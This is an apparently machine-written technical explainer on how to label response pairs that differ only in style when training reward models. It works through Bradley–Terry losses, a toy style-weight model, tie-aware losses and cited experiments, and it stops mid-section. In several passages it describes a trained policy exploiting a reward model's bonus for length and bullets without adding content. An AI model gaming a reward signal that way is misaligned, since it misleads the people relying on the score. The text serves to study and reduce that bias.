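# How to label response pairs that differ only in style when training reward models

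## What a style-only pair is and why its label matters

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers use one because training a chat assistant involves far more responses than people could grade. They collect a limited number of human judgments, fit the reward model to them, and then use its scores in place of human grades. The language model they train to earn high scores is called the policy, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

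Reward models often score style along with substance, so a long, bulleted or flattering answer can score higher than a plain one with the same content. Some developers counter this by adding training pairs whose responses differ only in style. Developers ordinarily label one response in each pair the winner, but a style-only pair has no obvious winner. They can label the pair a tie, label the plainer response the winner, or leave the pair unlabelled and penalise any difference in score.

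### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Each training example contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response a person (or, in some datasets, another language model) preferred. A pair with a marked winner is a strict preference. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual reward model as an ordinary language model with a small added output layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into one number, the score. The reward model scores the two responses separately. The margin, written m, is one response's score minus the other's.

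A statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the margin into a probability:

P(first response preferred) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Here σ is the logistic function, so a margin of 0 gives a probability of one half, a margin of 1 gives about 73%, and a margin of 3 gives about 95%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, minus log σ(m), where m is now the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the winner leads by 3, and 3.05 when the winner trails by 3.

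This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. When a pair is labeled with a strict preference, each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to 1 − σ(m), the probability that the reward model still gives to the wrong outcome. This factor shrinks as the margin m grows but never reaches zero. Within the data, only disagreement can keep margins finite, meaning pairs that the reward model can barely distinguish but that have opposite winners.

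Once the reward model is ready, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The reward model can also be used to select responses without further training. In *reWordBench*, for instance, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) drew 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Both methods make whatever raises the score more common in the output, whether or not anyone wanted more of it.

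### How length and formatting come to earn reward

The Bradley–Terry loss rewards a model for using any feature that helps predict the winner, including style. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted surface features in about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. The preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160. Lists appeared in 39% of the preferred responses and 32% of the others, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats this over-representation of longer responses among the winners as the reason reward models learn length as a stand-in for quality.

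A sharper count includes only pairs where the two responses differ on the feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports this count for 2,500 examples from the training data for a widely used family of open reward models. When only one response had list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For heavy jargon the figure was 54.4%, not much above the 50% expected by chance.

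None of these numbers shows that the list *caused* the win. A longer answer may contain more information, and a model that formats well may also give more accurate answers. But a reward model can lower its loss by adding a little to the score of every answer with a list, whether the list caused the win or only accompanied a better answer, so training doesn't teach it to distinguish the two cases.

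The usual name for such a property is a spurious feature: one that goes with winning in the training data and that the developer does not mean to count as quality. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, put length and formatting on this side of the line and factuality and relevance on the other. The word "spurious" can mislead here. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, are explicit that a spurious feature may well sway annotators; they call it spurious because, by design, it should not determine how the policy behaves. So the term records a decision by the developer as much as a fact about the data. (Their mathematics does go on to assume that changing only the style leaves people's preferences unchanged, and that is an empirical claim which may or may not hold.)

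Even a small bonus for style can do harm because the policy can learn to exploit it. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the format of a response is much easier than improving its content.

Recent reward models still have this problem, even when their training data has been curated to fix it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leading one on a standard benchmark, on maths questions with three kinds of answer: a concise correct one, a padded correct one nearly three times as long, and a wrong one. All five showed a length bias, but in different directions. An older model scored padded answers higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, scored padded answers lower, and could score a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. A correction for style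 can evidently overshoot, which is a good part of why the label should be chosen carefully.

### The style-only pair

A style-only pair consists of two responses to one prompt that have the same content and differ in length, format or tone. Suppose the prompt asks how to keep fresh basil. One response is a plain sentence:

> Stand the stems in a glass of water and keep it at room temperature; the fridge turns the leaves black.

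The other gives the same facts as a padded list:

> Here are some key points to keep in mind when storing fresh basil:
> - **Water:** Stand the stems of the basil in a glass of water.
> - **Temperature:** Be sure to keep the glass at room temperature.
> - **Fridge:** It is worth remembering that the fridge turns the leaves black.

The list is more than twice as long but adds no information. If a reward model gives it a higher score, the entire difference is a reward for style.

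*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains formally why these pairs are useful. It splits a response's features into core features, which preference depends on, and spurious ones. When two responses have identical core features but different spurious ones, the core part of the margin cancels and only the spurious part remains. An ordinary comparison mixes the two parts, and its label doesn't show how much each contributed. The paper's term for a pair with identical core features is "a tie", which builds one particular label into the definition, whereas "style-only pair" leaves the label open.

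Training needs too many of these pairs to write by hand, so developers rewrite existing responses automatically. Zhang and colleagues made their test pairs by removing a given pattern, such as bold text, from responses that contained it. *DynaCF* (2026) shortens redundant text while preserving the main answer, then rejects any rewrite that shares too few tokens (word fragments) with the original or loses a number from a maths or coding answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues built each test pair from two rewrites. A language model first exaggerated the feature in question, and a second rewrite produced a new base version. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that any traces of rewriting would appear in both.

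These methods only approximate "the same content". A check on shared tokens will pass a rewrite that drops "not", and a shortened answer may lose a caveat that some readers needed. If this happens often, a tie may be the wrong label for many of these pairs.

### Three labels and what each asks of the margin

For a style-only pair, let m be the score of the plainer response minus the score of the more elaborate one. Each of the three options then corresponds to a different term in the loss.

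| Choice | What the developer asserts | Term in the loss | What it asks of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | People would choose each response half the time | −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)] | Zero |
| Plainer-preferred label | The plainer response is better | −log σ(m) | Positive, and larger is always better |
| No label, consistency penalty | Nothing about preference, only that the scores should agree | α m² | As small as possible in either direction |

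The tie term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss averaged over both possible winners, and Srivastava and colleagues train on a term of this kind. It is the simplest way to express a tie, but some losses instead treat a tie as a third outcome with its own probability.

If the plainer response is labeled as preferred, the style-only pair is treated like any other strict preference, and training keeps pushing the two scores further apart, however large the gap already is. A developer who wants the plainer response to lead by a definite amount can use a variant of the loss that Lambert (2025) covers in an earlier edition of the same book. It subtracts a set amount k from the margin m, giving −log σ(m − k), so a lead of k now produces the same loss that equal scores did before. Bharadwaj and colleagues train on pairs that are similar to those with a plainer-preferred label. The loser in each pair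 is a response that a language model has rewritten to exaggerate a stylistic habit. The winner is a different response that had already been preferred to the loser's unedited version, so the two differ in content as well as style and the pair is not strictly style-only.

Wu and colleagues use a consistency penalty. They paraphrase each response automatically and add α times the squared difference between the two versions' scores to the training loss, where α sets how much agreement between the scores matters relative to fitting the human judgments. The developer doesn't need to judge which version people would pick, but must still believe that the two versions ought to score alike, which is a weaker commitment than a label.

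Labeling a style-only pair as a tie and adding a consistency penalty both train the reward model to give the two responses the same score. Labeling the plainer response as preferred trains the model to score it higher. Whether that is a mistake or a useful correction depends on how the rest of the training data affects the scores.

### A toy model with one style weight

A very simple reward model illustrates this. Every response is either plain or elaborate, and the model has one adjustable parameter, the style weight w. An elaborate response scores w points and a plain one scores zero. Moya and colleagues partly justify this simplification. They study direct preference optimisation, a method that skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons with the same kind of loss. They show that, for a simple class of policies, the method reduces to logistic regression on the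 differences between the two responses' features. The toy model is this regression with style as its only feature.

The data consist of 100 ordinary comparisons, each between an elaborate answer and a plain one. Content is balanced, meaning that neither side has the better content on the whole, so the toy model leaves content out. The elaborate answer won 70 times and the plain answer 30 times. The total loss is

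L(w) = −70 log σ(w) − 30 log σ(−w)

Its slope is 100 σ(w) − 70, which is zero when σ(w) = 0.7. The fitted weight is therefore

w = log(70/30) ≈ 0.85

This value of w gives the lowest total loss, 61.1, compared with 69.3 for a reward model that ignores style (w = 0). Seventy wins in a hundred is slightly more than is typical in real data. Bharadwaj and colleagues found 65.5% for list-style formatting, which would give a weight of 0.64.

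With a weight of 0.85, the policy gains 0.85 points by turning a plain answer into a padded list with no new content. Style can also outweigh a real difference in content. If a reward model that also scored content had the same style weight and rated a plain answer's content half a point above an elaborate one's, the elaborate answer would still score 0.35 points higher overall.

The toy model doesn't explain why the elaborate answers won. The raters may have liked how they looked, or the formatting may have come with something useful that balancing the content failed to catch. The model only provides a starting value for the style weight, w. We can then compare labels by where w ends up after the developer adds 100 style-only pairs to these 100 comparisons and fits it again. The two scores in every added pair differ by exactly w, so the new pairs affect only the style weight.

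Ranking accuracy is one of two measures used to judge the outcome. It is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the better response (usually the one people chose) higher than the other. The size of the margin doesn't affect this measure, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

Calibration is how closely a reward model's implied preference probabilities match how often people choose each response. The standard test, given in *RewardUQ* (2026), groups the predictions by probability, compares each group with the observed frequency, and averages the gaps.

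On its own 100 comparisons, the baseline is as accurate and as well calibrated as a model that sees only style can be. It ranks 70 pairs correctly and predicts a 70% chance for an event that happened 70% of the time. Neither figure shows that the policy can now gain 0.85 points by adding bullets.

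## Labeling the pair a tie within the ordinary loss

The toy reward model ended up with a style weight of 0.85. A developer who thinks style shouldn't count at all wants that weight to be zero. The most direct way to push it toward zero, without changing the loss, is to add style-only pairs to the training data with a balanced tie label, which means each response wins half the time.

Labeling the pair a tie has several advantages. Nobody has to judge which style is better. Training pushes the style weight less as the two scores get closer and stops pushing it when they are equal, whereas labeling the plainer response as preferred would keep pushing it. Some developers already collect near-equal pairs but discard them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) quotes the team behind Meta's Llama 3, who trained only on pairs with a clearly better response. There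 is also a theory of why ties should work, supported by experiments, though nearly all of them use artificial data.

### The loss and its gradient

As before, m is the plainer response's score minus the more elaborate one's. The balanced tie loss averages the ordinary loss over the two possible winners:

ℓ(m) = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

Since σ(m)σ(−m) equals 1 / (4 cosh²(m/2)), an equivalent form is log(2 cosh(m/2)). The loss is symmetric in m and lowest at m = 0, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. It can't go lower, because no prediction beats even odds on a fair coin. Its slope is

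dℓ/dm = ½ [σ(m) − σ(−m)] = ½ tanh(m/2)

The slope of the loss is 0.025 at a margin of 0.1, 0.23 at a margin of 1 and 0.45 at a margin of 3, and it never exceeds one half. Training moves the margin against the slope, so it shrinks the gap between the two scores, whichever response scores higher.

Labeling each response the winner equally often pulls their scores together, because the Bradley–Terry loss pushes harder when the model gave the label a low probability. Suppose the elaborate response leads by 1. A label that names it the winner pushes the lead up with strength 0.27, the probability the model gave to the other outcome. A label that names the plain response the winner pushes the lead down with strength 0.73. The average is a downward push of 0.23. Once the scores are equal, both pushes have strength 0.5 and cancel.

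For small margins the loss is close to log 2 + m²/8, so a tie acts much like a squared penalty on the score difference. For large margins the loss grows only like |m|/2, which stops a few pairs with very different scores from dominating training.

### A target of one half, both orders, or a random winner

A developer can record the same tie in the data in several ways, one of which is to use a soft target. The general loss is −t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m), where t is 1 if the plainer response won and 0 if it lost. Setting t to one half gives ℓ(m).

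Another way to label a tie is to enter the pair twice, with each response as the winner once. The two losses add up to 2ℓ(m), so the developer should halve the weight of each copy or accept that the pair counts double. The last way is to flip a coin for the winner and enter the pair once. The loss is then −log σ(m) half the time and −log σ(−m) the other half, which averages to ℓ(m). Moya and colleagues use the coin flip because standard training code can then treat ties as ordinary pairs. They also warn against labels that all point the same way, which would add a bias.

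These forms give the same slope on average but differ in noise. With a random winner, the slope from a single draw is σ(m) − 1 if the plainer response wins and σ(m) if it loses. The average is σ(m) − ½, the same ½ tanh(m/2) as before, but each draw differs from it by exactly ½, whatever the margin. At a margin of 0.1, the average slope is 0.025, a twentieth of that noise, so it takes about 400 draws to average the noise down to the size of the slope. A soft target has no such noise. Entering both orders adds some noise within a pass through the data, because the two copies may land in different batches, but it largely cancels by the end of the pass.

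It also matters when the developer flips the coin. If the developer flips again at every pass, the labels average out over time. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues flip once per pair before training and keep the result, so the random labels become a fixed part of the data. With many passes over these labels, a large network could memorise which response won each flip and push apart the two scores that the tie should bring together. Their language-model runs make only one pass, which limits this risk. Training on both orders or using the soft target avoids the problem, because no pair of scores can satisfy two opposite labels.

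### Ties in the toy model

Now add n balanced ties to the 100 ordinary comparisons. Each tie counts as half a win for the elaborate response and half a win for the plain one, so the total loss is

L(w) = −(70 + n/2) log σ(w) − (30 + n/2) log σ(−w)

and the fitted style weight is

w = log [(70 + n/2) / (30 + n/2)]

| Ties added | Style weight w |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.41 |
| 300 | 0.20 |
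| 1,000 | 0.07 |

With 100 ties the weight roughly halves, so the policy still gains by padding, but by 0.41 points instead of 0.85. A plain answer whose content is half a point better now scores 0.09 above an elaborate one instead of 0.35 below it.

The weight stays above zero for any finite number of ties, because the numerator always exceeds the denominator. At w = 0 the ties contribute no gradient, while the ordinary comparisons, in which elaborate answers win 70 times, still push the weight up. Balanced ties therefore can't make the model penalize elaborate answers, but they also can't remove all of the bias while the ordinary data contain it. They also make the model less well calibrated on the ordinary data. It still ranks 70 of the 100 pairs correctly, but it now gives the elaborate answer a 60% chance of winning when it won 70% of the time.

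In the toy model, the weight also depends on chance when each tie's winner is picked once at random. Among 100 ties, the elaborate response wins 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The weight is 0.30 if it wins 45 times and 0.51 if it wins 55 times. With thousands of ties, this variation is too small to matter.

### Why ordinary comparisons put weight on style

The toy model has style as its only feature. Moya and colleagues work out what happens when a model scores content as well. They describe each comparison by its feature differences, winner minus loser, with a core part for content and a spurious part for style. Their main analysis concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), but an appendix shows that fitting a linear reward model is a special case of the same problem. For one content feature with weight c and one style feature with weight s, their solution for that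 case reduces to

s = (2D − C·c) / V

Here D is the average style difference between winner and loser, V is the average squared style difference, and C is the average product of the style difference and the content difference. The formula is an approximation for small margins. In the toy data, D is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, V is 1 and C is 0, so the formula gives a style weight of 0.8, compared with the exact value of 0.85.

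In the formula, the style weight can be nonzero for two reasons. If winners are more elaborate on average, D is positive and adds directly to the style weight, which the paper calls mean spurious bias. If style differences are correlated with content differences, C is nonzero and some of the content weight shifts to style, which the paper calls correlation leakage. Leakage can occur even when winners and losers are equally elaborate on average. In that case, a positive correlation produces a *negative* style weight, so the model isn't always biased toward the more elaborate response.

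Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) stress in a post about the work, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, that this happens even when every preference label is correct and the data are unlimited. But the theorem holds only "generically", meaning outside a set of exact coincidences, and the textbook case is one of them. In that case, people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and depend only on content, and the reward model can read the relevant content without error. Then 2D equals C·c, the two routes cancel, and the fitted style weight is zero however strongly style and content are correlated.

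This is unlikely to hold for real reward models, because they measure quality imperfectly. If a model can't verify whether an answer is correct, and correct answers tend to be well formatted, then formatting helps predict the winner, and using it lowers the loss. The synthetic data in *Selective Tie Learning* have this structure. A hidden quality determines the labels, and the core features and style features are both noisy measurements of it.

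More data of the same kind doesn't help. If the developer collected 100,000 toy comparisons instead of 100 and elaborate answers still won 70% of them, the fitted weight would still be 0.85, only estimated more precisely. Moya and colleagues prove this more generally by splitting a model's shortfall in deployment into two parts. One comes from having a finite sample and shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. The other is the gap between the best model for the training data and the best model for the conditions of use. It depends on how far the two situations differ, and more data from the training distribution doesn't reduce it. In a simulation where the style features reverse their relation to quality at test time, increasing the number of training pairs from 200 to 50,000 raised accuracy a little on familiar data, but accuracy on the reversed data stayed just below chance.

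They also note that a style weight is harmless as long as style predicts quality as it did in training. That relationship is unreliable for a reward model, because the policy can add bullets without adding the quality that came with them in training.

A small simulation in the same paper shows the extreme case for a reward model. In one kind of comparison, a core feature whose correct weight is 0.1 always appears together with a style feature whose correct weight is zero. These comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights, so training that starts both at zero splits the sum equally between them, no matter how many such comparisons it uses. In the simulation, adding ties between responses that differ only in the style feature drives that feature's weight toward zero.

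### How ties shrink the style weight and spare the content

A tie with identical content has a content difference of zero. Its style difference is not zero, but the balanced label makes the difference between winner and loser average out. Ties therefore add nothing to the top of the formula for s. They add only to the average squared style difference at the bottom. If a share α of the training pairs are strict preferences and the rest are ties, the formula becomes

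s = α(2D − C·c) / (αV + (1 − α)T)

where T is the average squared style difference within the ties. Moya and colleagues describe this as adding curvature only along the spurious directions: the loss becomes steeper in the style weights, so a given pull from the ordinary comparisons moves them less. Ordinary weight decay, a penalty on all large parameters, would shrink the content weights too.

If the top of the fraction doesn't grow, the style weight falls to at most this fraction of its old value:

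αV / (αV + (1 − α)T)

With 70% strict pairs and a variance ratio T/V of 5, the remaining fraction of the style weight is at most 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 5) = 0.7 / 2.2, or about 0.32, so making 30% of the data ties removes at least two thirds of the style weight. A ratio of 5 means that the style gap within a tie is typically about 2.2 times as large as in an ordinary comparison. If the gaps were the same size, the same share of ties would guarantee only a fall to 0.7. A developer who rewrites responses to make ties therefore benefits from making the stylistic contrast strong.

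The toy model has equal numbers of ties and strict pairs and equal style gaps, so the bound is one half. Its style weight fell from 0.85 to 0.41, a ratio of 0.48, which is consistent with the bound. In a larger simulation with five core and five spurious features, Moya and colleagues found that the style weights shrank as the formula predicts when 50% to 100% of the pairs were strict.

Adding ties changes the content weights only indirectly, as the model stops using style to stand in for content. Moya and colleagues compared the content weights with those of a model trained without the style features. Adding ties closed about four fifths of the gap between the two sets of weights, while the overall size of the content weights changed much less.

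The two responses don't need to have exactly the same content. The researchers repeated the simulation with near-ties, whose content differences had a variance of 0.1, compared with 5 for style, and the style weights again fell close to the prediction. Small content differences act as a mild penalty on the content weights. By the researchers' formula, when 70% of pairs are strict, the near-ties add about 4% as much curvature in the content directions as the strict pairs supply. But the simulation drew the content and style differences independently. A rewriting tool that drops a caveat every time it shortens an answer would break that independence, because the shorter response would be consistently worse.

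### What the theory assumes

The results hold for a log-linear policy, whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of fixed features (up to a normalising constant). Training can change the weights but, unlike in a neural network, can't create new features or merge old ones.

They also require small margins, because the derivation replaces σ(m) with a straight line. The error in the implied probability is under 0.02 for margins up to 1 and under 0.12 for margins up to 2, so the approximation is good for near-even pairs and poor for confident ones. In one of the paper's simulations, margins grew past 1 during training and the style weights ended above the predicted values. Because the slope of the actual loss saturates, a tie with a margin of 5 pushes only slightly harder than one with a margin of 3, whereas in the straight-line version the push grows in proportion to the margin.

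The condition "if the top of the fraction doesn't grow" is needed because the top contains the content weight c, which readjusts when ties are added to the data. The result therefore depends on the assumption that this readjustment doesn't undo the gain. The condition holds automatically when content and style are uncorrelated.

The most contestable assumption, which the paper calls invariance, is that style alone doesn't change people's preferences. If raters simply like lists, a tie label records the developer's view of what should count, not what people would choose.

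### A neural network and a hotel recommender

Moya and colleagues first tested whether the mechanism holds outside the linear setting by training a small neural network to score synthetic items. A hidden quality determined the preferences. The core features tracked this quality, and in training the spurious features did too. A fixed random network mixed all the features before they reached the scoring network, so no input corresponded neatly to style.

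The network trained on strict pairs alone ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly when the correlation between spurious features and quality reversed, far worse than guessing. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs didn't improve its accuracy. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy on the reversed pairs rose to about 70% and accuracy on familiar pairs held up. The benefit appeared only as the training set grew, because with few pairs, sampling error is much larger than the bias that ties remove.

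Without ties, the network's accuracy was 70 percentage points higher when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they conflicted. Ties cut that gap to about 45 points, so the network still relied on those features. This fits the toy model, where ties shrink the style weight but never eliminate it.

In the language-model experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, to recommend hotels, using DPO on 5,000 strict pairs of hotel descriptions. Price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and similar details did not affect quality but correlated with it almost perfectly in training. For the ties, the researchers paired hotels of nearly equal quality, gave one the most attractive irrelevant details and the other the least attractive, and picked the winner at random.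 As a control, they made ties in which the irrelevant details still correlated with the small remaining difference in quality.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Plus control ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Plus high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

High-contrast ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by more than 22 points without lowering it on familiar data. The control ties account for more than half of that gain, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on separating style from quality. The paper attributes this part to the random labels and small quality differences, which act as a weak general constraint on the model. Both runs added the same number of ties, so the other 10 points come from the contrast in style.

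Ties probably made up 30% of the data in this experiment, or roughly 2,100 ties on top of the 5,000 strict pairs. The paper's appendix states that share and lists a strict share of 0.7. The discussion section instead gives α = 0.3, which by the paper's own definition would mean 30% strict pairs, but this looks like a slip. Fewer ties would also have helped, since in a separate sweep over the share of ties, a 10% share raised reversed accuracy by 11.4 points and a 50% share raised it by 22.3.

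It is less certain how far this carries over to reward models and style-only pairs, because the experiment trained a policy directly, on templated text in which irrelevant details correlated almost perfectly with quality. Length and formatting are much weaker predictors in real comparisons, so there is less bias to remove and the gain is probably smaller. Moya and colleagues list evaluation on natural preference data as a next step.

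### Which ties have the most effect

The slope of the tie loss is ½ tanh(m/2), which is zero when the model scores both responses equally, so such a pair has no effect on average. If a reward model has no bias about bold text, training it on thousands of pairs that differ only in bold text wastes computation, and picking the winners at random also adds noise. *Selective Tie Learning* develops this into a method for choosing ties from a large pool.

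A tie pushes the model's weights with a strength set by the margin, in a direction that depends on which style features the pair contrasts and how the rest of the data constrain the weights. Once the other weights readjust, a tie can even increase the model's overall reliance on style. Working this out for each pair requires the curvature of the loss and some measure of style reliance, and it takes a lot of computation for a large model.

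The margin alone is a good substitute. If the style differences in the pool follow a bell curve with the same shape as those in the ordinary data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m tanh(m/2), where m is the margin. A larger margin increases the benefit because it produces a larger gradient and suggests that the pair contrasts the features the model relies on. By this formula, a tie with a margin of 3 has about 22 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.5.

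The developer first trains a reward model on strict preferences alone and uses it to score both responses in every candidate tie. The developer then keeps the ties whose two scores differ most and trains again from the start with those ties included.

Moya and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 strict comparisons and a pool of 2,000 ties. One task was a revised version of the hotel recommendations. The other, which was closer to the style-only pairs of chat training, used real prompts from a safety dataset, each with a real safe response and a real unsafe one. The safe response always won, and the researchers inserted small blue diamond emojis into both responses, usually more into the safe one. To make a tie, they paired a safe response with the same text stripped of its diamonds. At test time they reversed the correlation, so that the unsafe response usually had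 more diamonds.

They also measured margins on held-out ties, which directly shows how much style changes the model's score. Without ties in training, the typical margin (the root mean square) was 5.2 for hotels and 4.5 for emojis.

| Ties added | Hotels: accuracy, reversed | Hotels: typical margin | Emojis: accuracy, reversed | Emojis: typical margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 2.3 | 59.3% | 2.3 |
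| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 1.2 | 68.4% | 1.4 |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 0.7 | 75.5% | 0.8 |

On hotels, 500 well-chosen ties worked nearly as well as the full pool, but on emojis the full pool was still clearly better. Selecting ties therefore saves computation on emojis but doesn't substitute for using more of them. A single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, gave the same ordering with 500 ties (62.6% against 27.2% on hotels and 71.1% against 63.4% on emojis).

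In the emoji task, unlike in the first hotel experiment, training with all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on data like the training set, from 96.1% to 92.6%. A drop like this is expected when a shortcut predicts the label, because a model that stops using the shortcut loses some accuracy wherever it still works.

Adding ties to a finished model worked less well than retraining from scratch. When the researchers continued training the model they had trained on strict pairs, accuracy on the reversed test improved, but the typical margin on held-out hotel ties rose from 5.2 to 5.7. The model had become better at picking the right hotel without becoming less sensitive to irrelevant details. A developer who checks only accuracy would miss this, so margins on held-out style-only pairs are worth measuring too.

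Selecting pairs by margin carries a risk that these experiments could not reveal, because their ties had equal content by construction. In a pool of automatic rewrites, some pairs will accidentally differ in content, for instance because the rewrite dropped a "not". A good reward model correctly gives such a pair a large margin, so selection would favour these faulty pairs, and labelling them ties would train the model to ignore the error. Checking the pairs with the largest margins by hand would reduce this risk.

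### Does this merely change the dataset?

Labeling these pairs as ties adds data in which style doesn't predict winning. One could call this cheating, since such data would unsurprisingly help if the problem is that style predicts winning in the existing data. A developer could do the same by collecting ordinary comparisons in which short answers win as often as long ones.

But those comparisons are expensive because each requires people to make a new judgment between responses that differ in content. Those people may also be swayed by the style that the developer is trying to neutralise. For a tie, the developer can create the pair by automatically rewriting a response and choose the label with a coin flip. The original comparisons stay in the data, so the model still learns about content from them.

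Ties can also affect features that nobody has listed, because a balanced label removes the link between winning and every property that differs within the pair. If a rewrite meant to change length also makes the tone less confident, the tie can reduce the weight the model gives to confidence too. Moya and colleagues therefore suggest varying several candidate features, such as verbosity and formatting, when the developer doesn't know which one the model has learned.

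Tie labels do have the limit raised in the objection, since someone must be able to tell that the two responses are equally good. If confident answers look better at a glance but a careful reader sees through the confidence, ties that reader approves will reduce the reward for sounding confident. But if invented citations fool the careful reader too, a sound answer and a fabricated one will pass as a tie, and training will bring their scores together.

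## Losses that treat a tie as a third outcome

A balanced tie label sets the target of a two-outcome loss to one half, which means that people would choose each response equally often. The target is the same whether people think the responses are equally good or half of them love lists and the other half hate them. People who compare two responses sometimes answer that neither is better, and a tie-aware loss gives this answer its own probability. For every pair, the reward model then predicts how likely people are to prefer the first response, prefer the second or call a tie.

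The two usual models for ties are those of P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967) and Roger Davidson (1970). Each extends the Bradley–Terry model with one parameter, ν (nu), that sets how common ties are. For style-only pairs, the main difficulty is choosing ν, because the developer creates the ties and so decides how many there are.

### Two models of a tie

Rao and Kupper assumed that judges can't perceive very small differences. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* recounts, a judge in their model sees the difference between two items with some random error and declares a tie if it falls below a threshold. The threshold is log ν, which gives

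P(first response wins) = σ(m − log ν)

P(second response wins) = σ(−m − log ν)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) σ(m − log ν) σ(−m − log ν)

where m is the first response's score minus the second's. At ν = 1 the threshold is zero, ties never happen, and the model is Bradley–Terry again.

Davidson started from a different requirement. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a win against a loss are e^m, and he wanted this to stay true among the comparisons that don't end in a tie. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. The result is

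P(first response wins) = e^(m/2) / (2 cosh(m/2) + 2ν)

P(tie) = ν / (cosh(m/2) + ν)

The Davidson model reduces to Bradley–Terry at ν = 0, while the Rao–Kupper model does so at ν = 1, so the two parameters are on different scales. When two responses have equal scores, they tie with probability ν/(ν + 1) under Davidson and (ν − 1)/(ν + 1) under Rao–Kupper. Equal responses therefore tie half the time when ν is 1 in Davidson or 3 in Rao–Kupper.

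The table gives the first response's chances of a win, a tie and a loss as rounded percentages, so some rows don't add up to 100.

| Margin | Bradley–Terry | Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | Davidson, ν = 1 | Rao–Kupper, ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 25 / 50 / 25 | 25 / 50 / 25 | 17 / 67 / 17 |
| 1 | 73 / 0 / 27 | 48 / 42 / 11 | 39 / 47 / 14 | 35 / 58 / 7 |
| 2 | 88 / 0 / 12 | 71 / 25 / 4 | 53 / 39 / 7 | 60 / 38 / 3 |

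Ties become less likely as the margin grows in both models, but more slowly in Davidson's.

### What the losses do to the margin

The loss for a pair labeled as a tie is minus the log of the tie probability. For Rao–Kupper this is

−log σ(m − log ν) − log σ(−m − log ν) − log(ν² − 1)

The last term doesn't depend on m, so it has no effect on the scores. Differentiating the other two gives the slope

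σ(m + log ν) − σ(log ν − m)

Davidson's tie loss is log(cosh(m/2) + ν) − log ν, with slope

½ sinh(m/2) / (cosh(m/2) + ν)

Both slopes are zero when the scores are equal and otherwise have the same sign as m, so training pulls the two scores together. At a margin of 1, the slope is 0.37 for Rao–Kupper with ν = 3 and 0.12 for Davidson with ν = 1, compared with 0.23 for the balanced tie loss. In both formulas, a larger ν makes the slope smaller at any given margin, because when the model already assigns a high probability to ties, another tie is weak evidence that the scores should be closer.

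As ν goes to zero, the slope of Davidson's tie loss becomes ½ tanh(m/2), the same as the slope of the balanced tie loss. The loss itself becomes log cosh(m/2) plus a constant that grows without limit but has no effect on training, because it doesn't depend on m. The balanced tie loss is therefore a limiting case of Davidson's. As ν goes to 1 in the Rao–Kupper tie loss, the slope becomes tanh(m/2), twice that of the balanced tie loss.

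Davidson's model with ν = 1 is even closer to the ordinary loss. In that case the probabilities factor:

P(first response wins) = σ(m/2)²

P(tie) = 2 σ(m/2) σ(−m/2)

These are the probabilities for two independent Bradley–Terry votes at half the margin, where a split vote counts as a tie. The loss for a strict preference is then twice the ordinary loss at half the margin, and the tie loss is twice the balanced tie loss at half the margin, minus a constant. Minimising this loss therefore gives the same reward model as training with balanced ties, except that every score is doubled.

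Rao–Kupper changes the loss on strict preferences as well as on ties. For a strict preference, the loss becomes −log σ(m − log ν), which is the loss from the first section with a required lead of k = log ν. A preferred response that leads by exactly log ν (1.10 for ν = 3, 1.61 for ν = 5) still has only a 50% predicted chance of winning, so training pushes hard for a bigger lead. With equal scores and ν = 5, the push on a strict pair has strength 0.83, compared with 0.5 without the log ν term.

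The Rao–Kupper tie loss is the sum of two of these shifted losses, one for each possible winner. A developer who has fixed ν can therefore use standard training code by subtracting log ν from every winner's lead and entering each tie in both orders at full weight.

### The toy model with ν = 5

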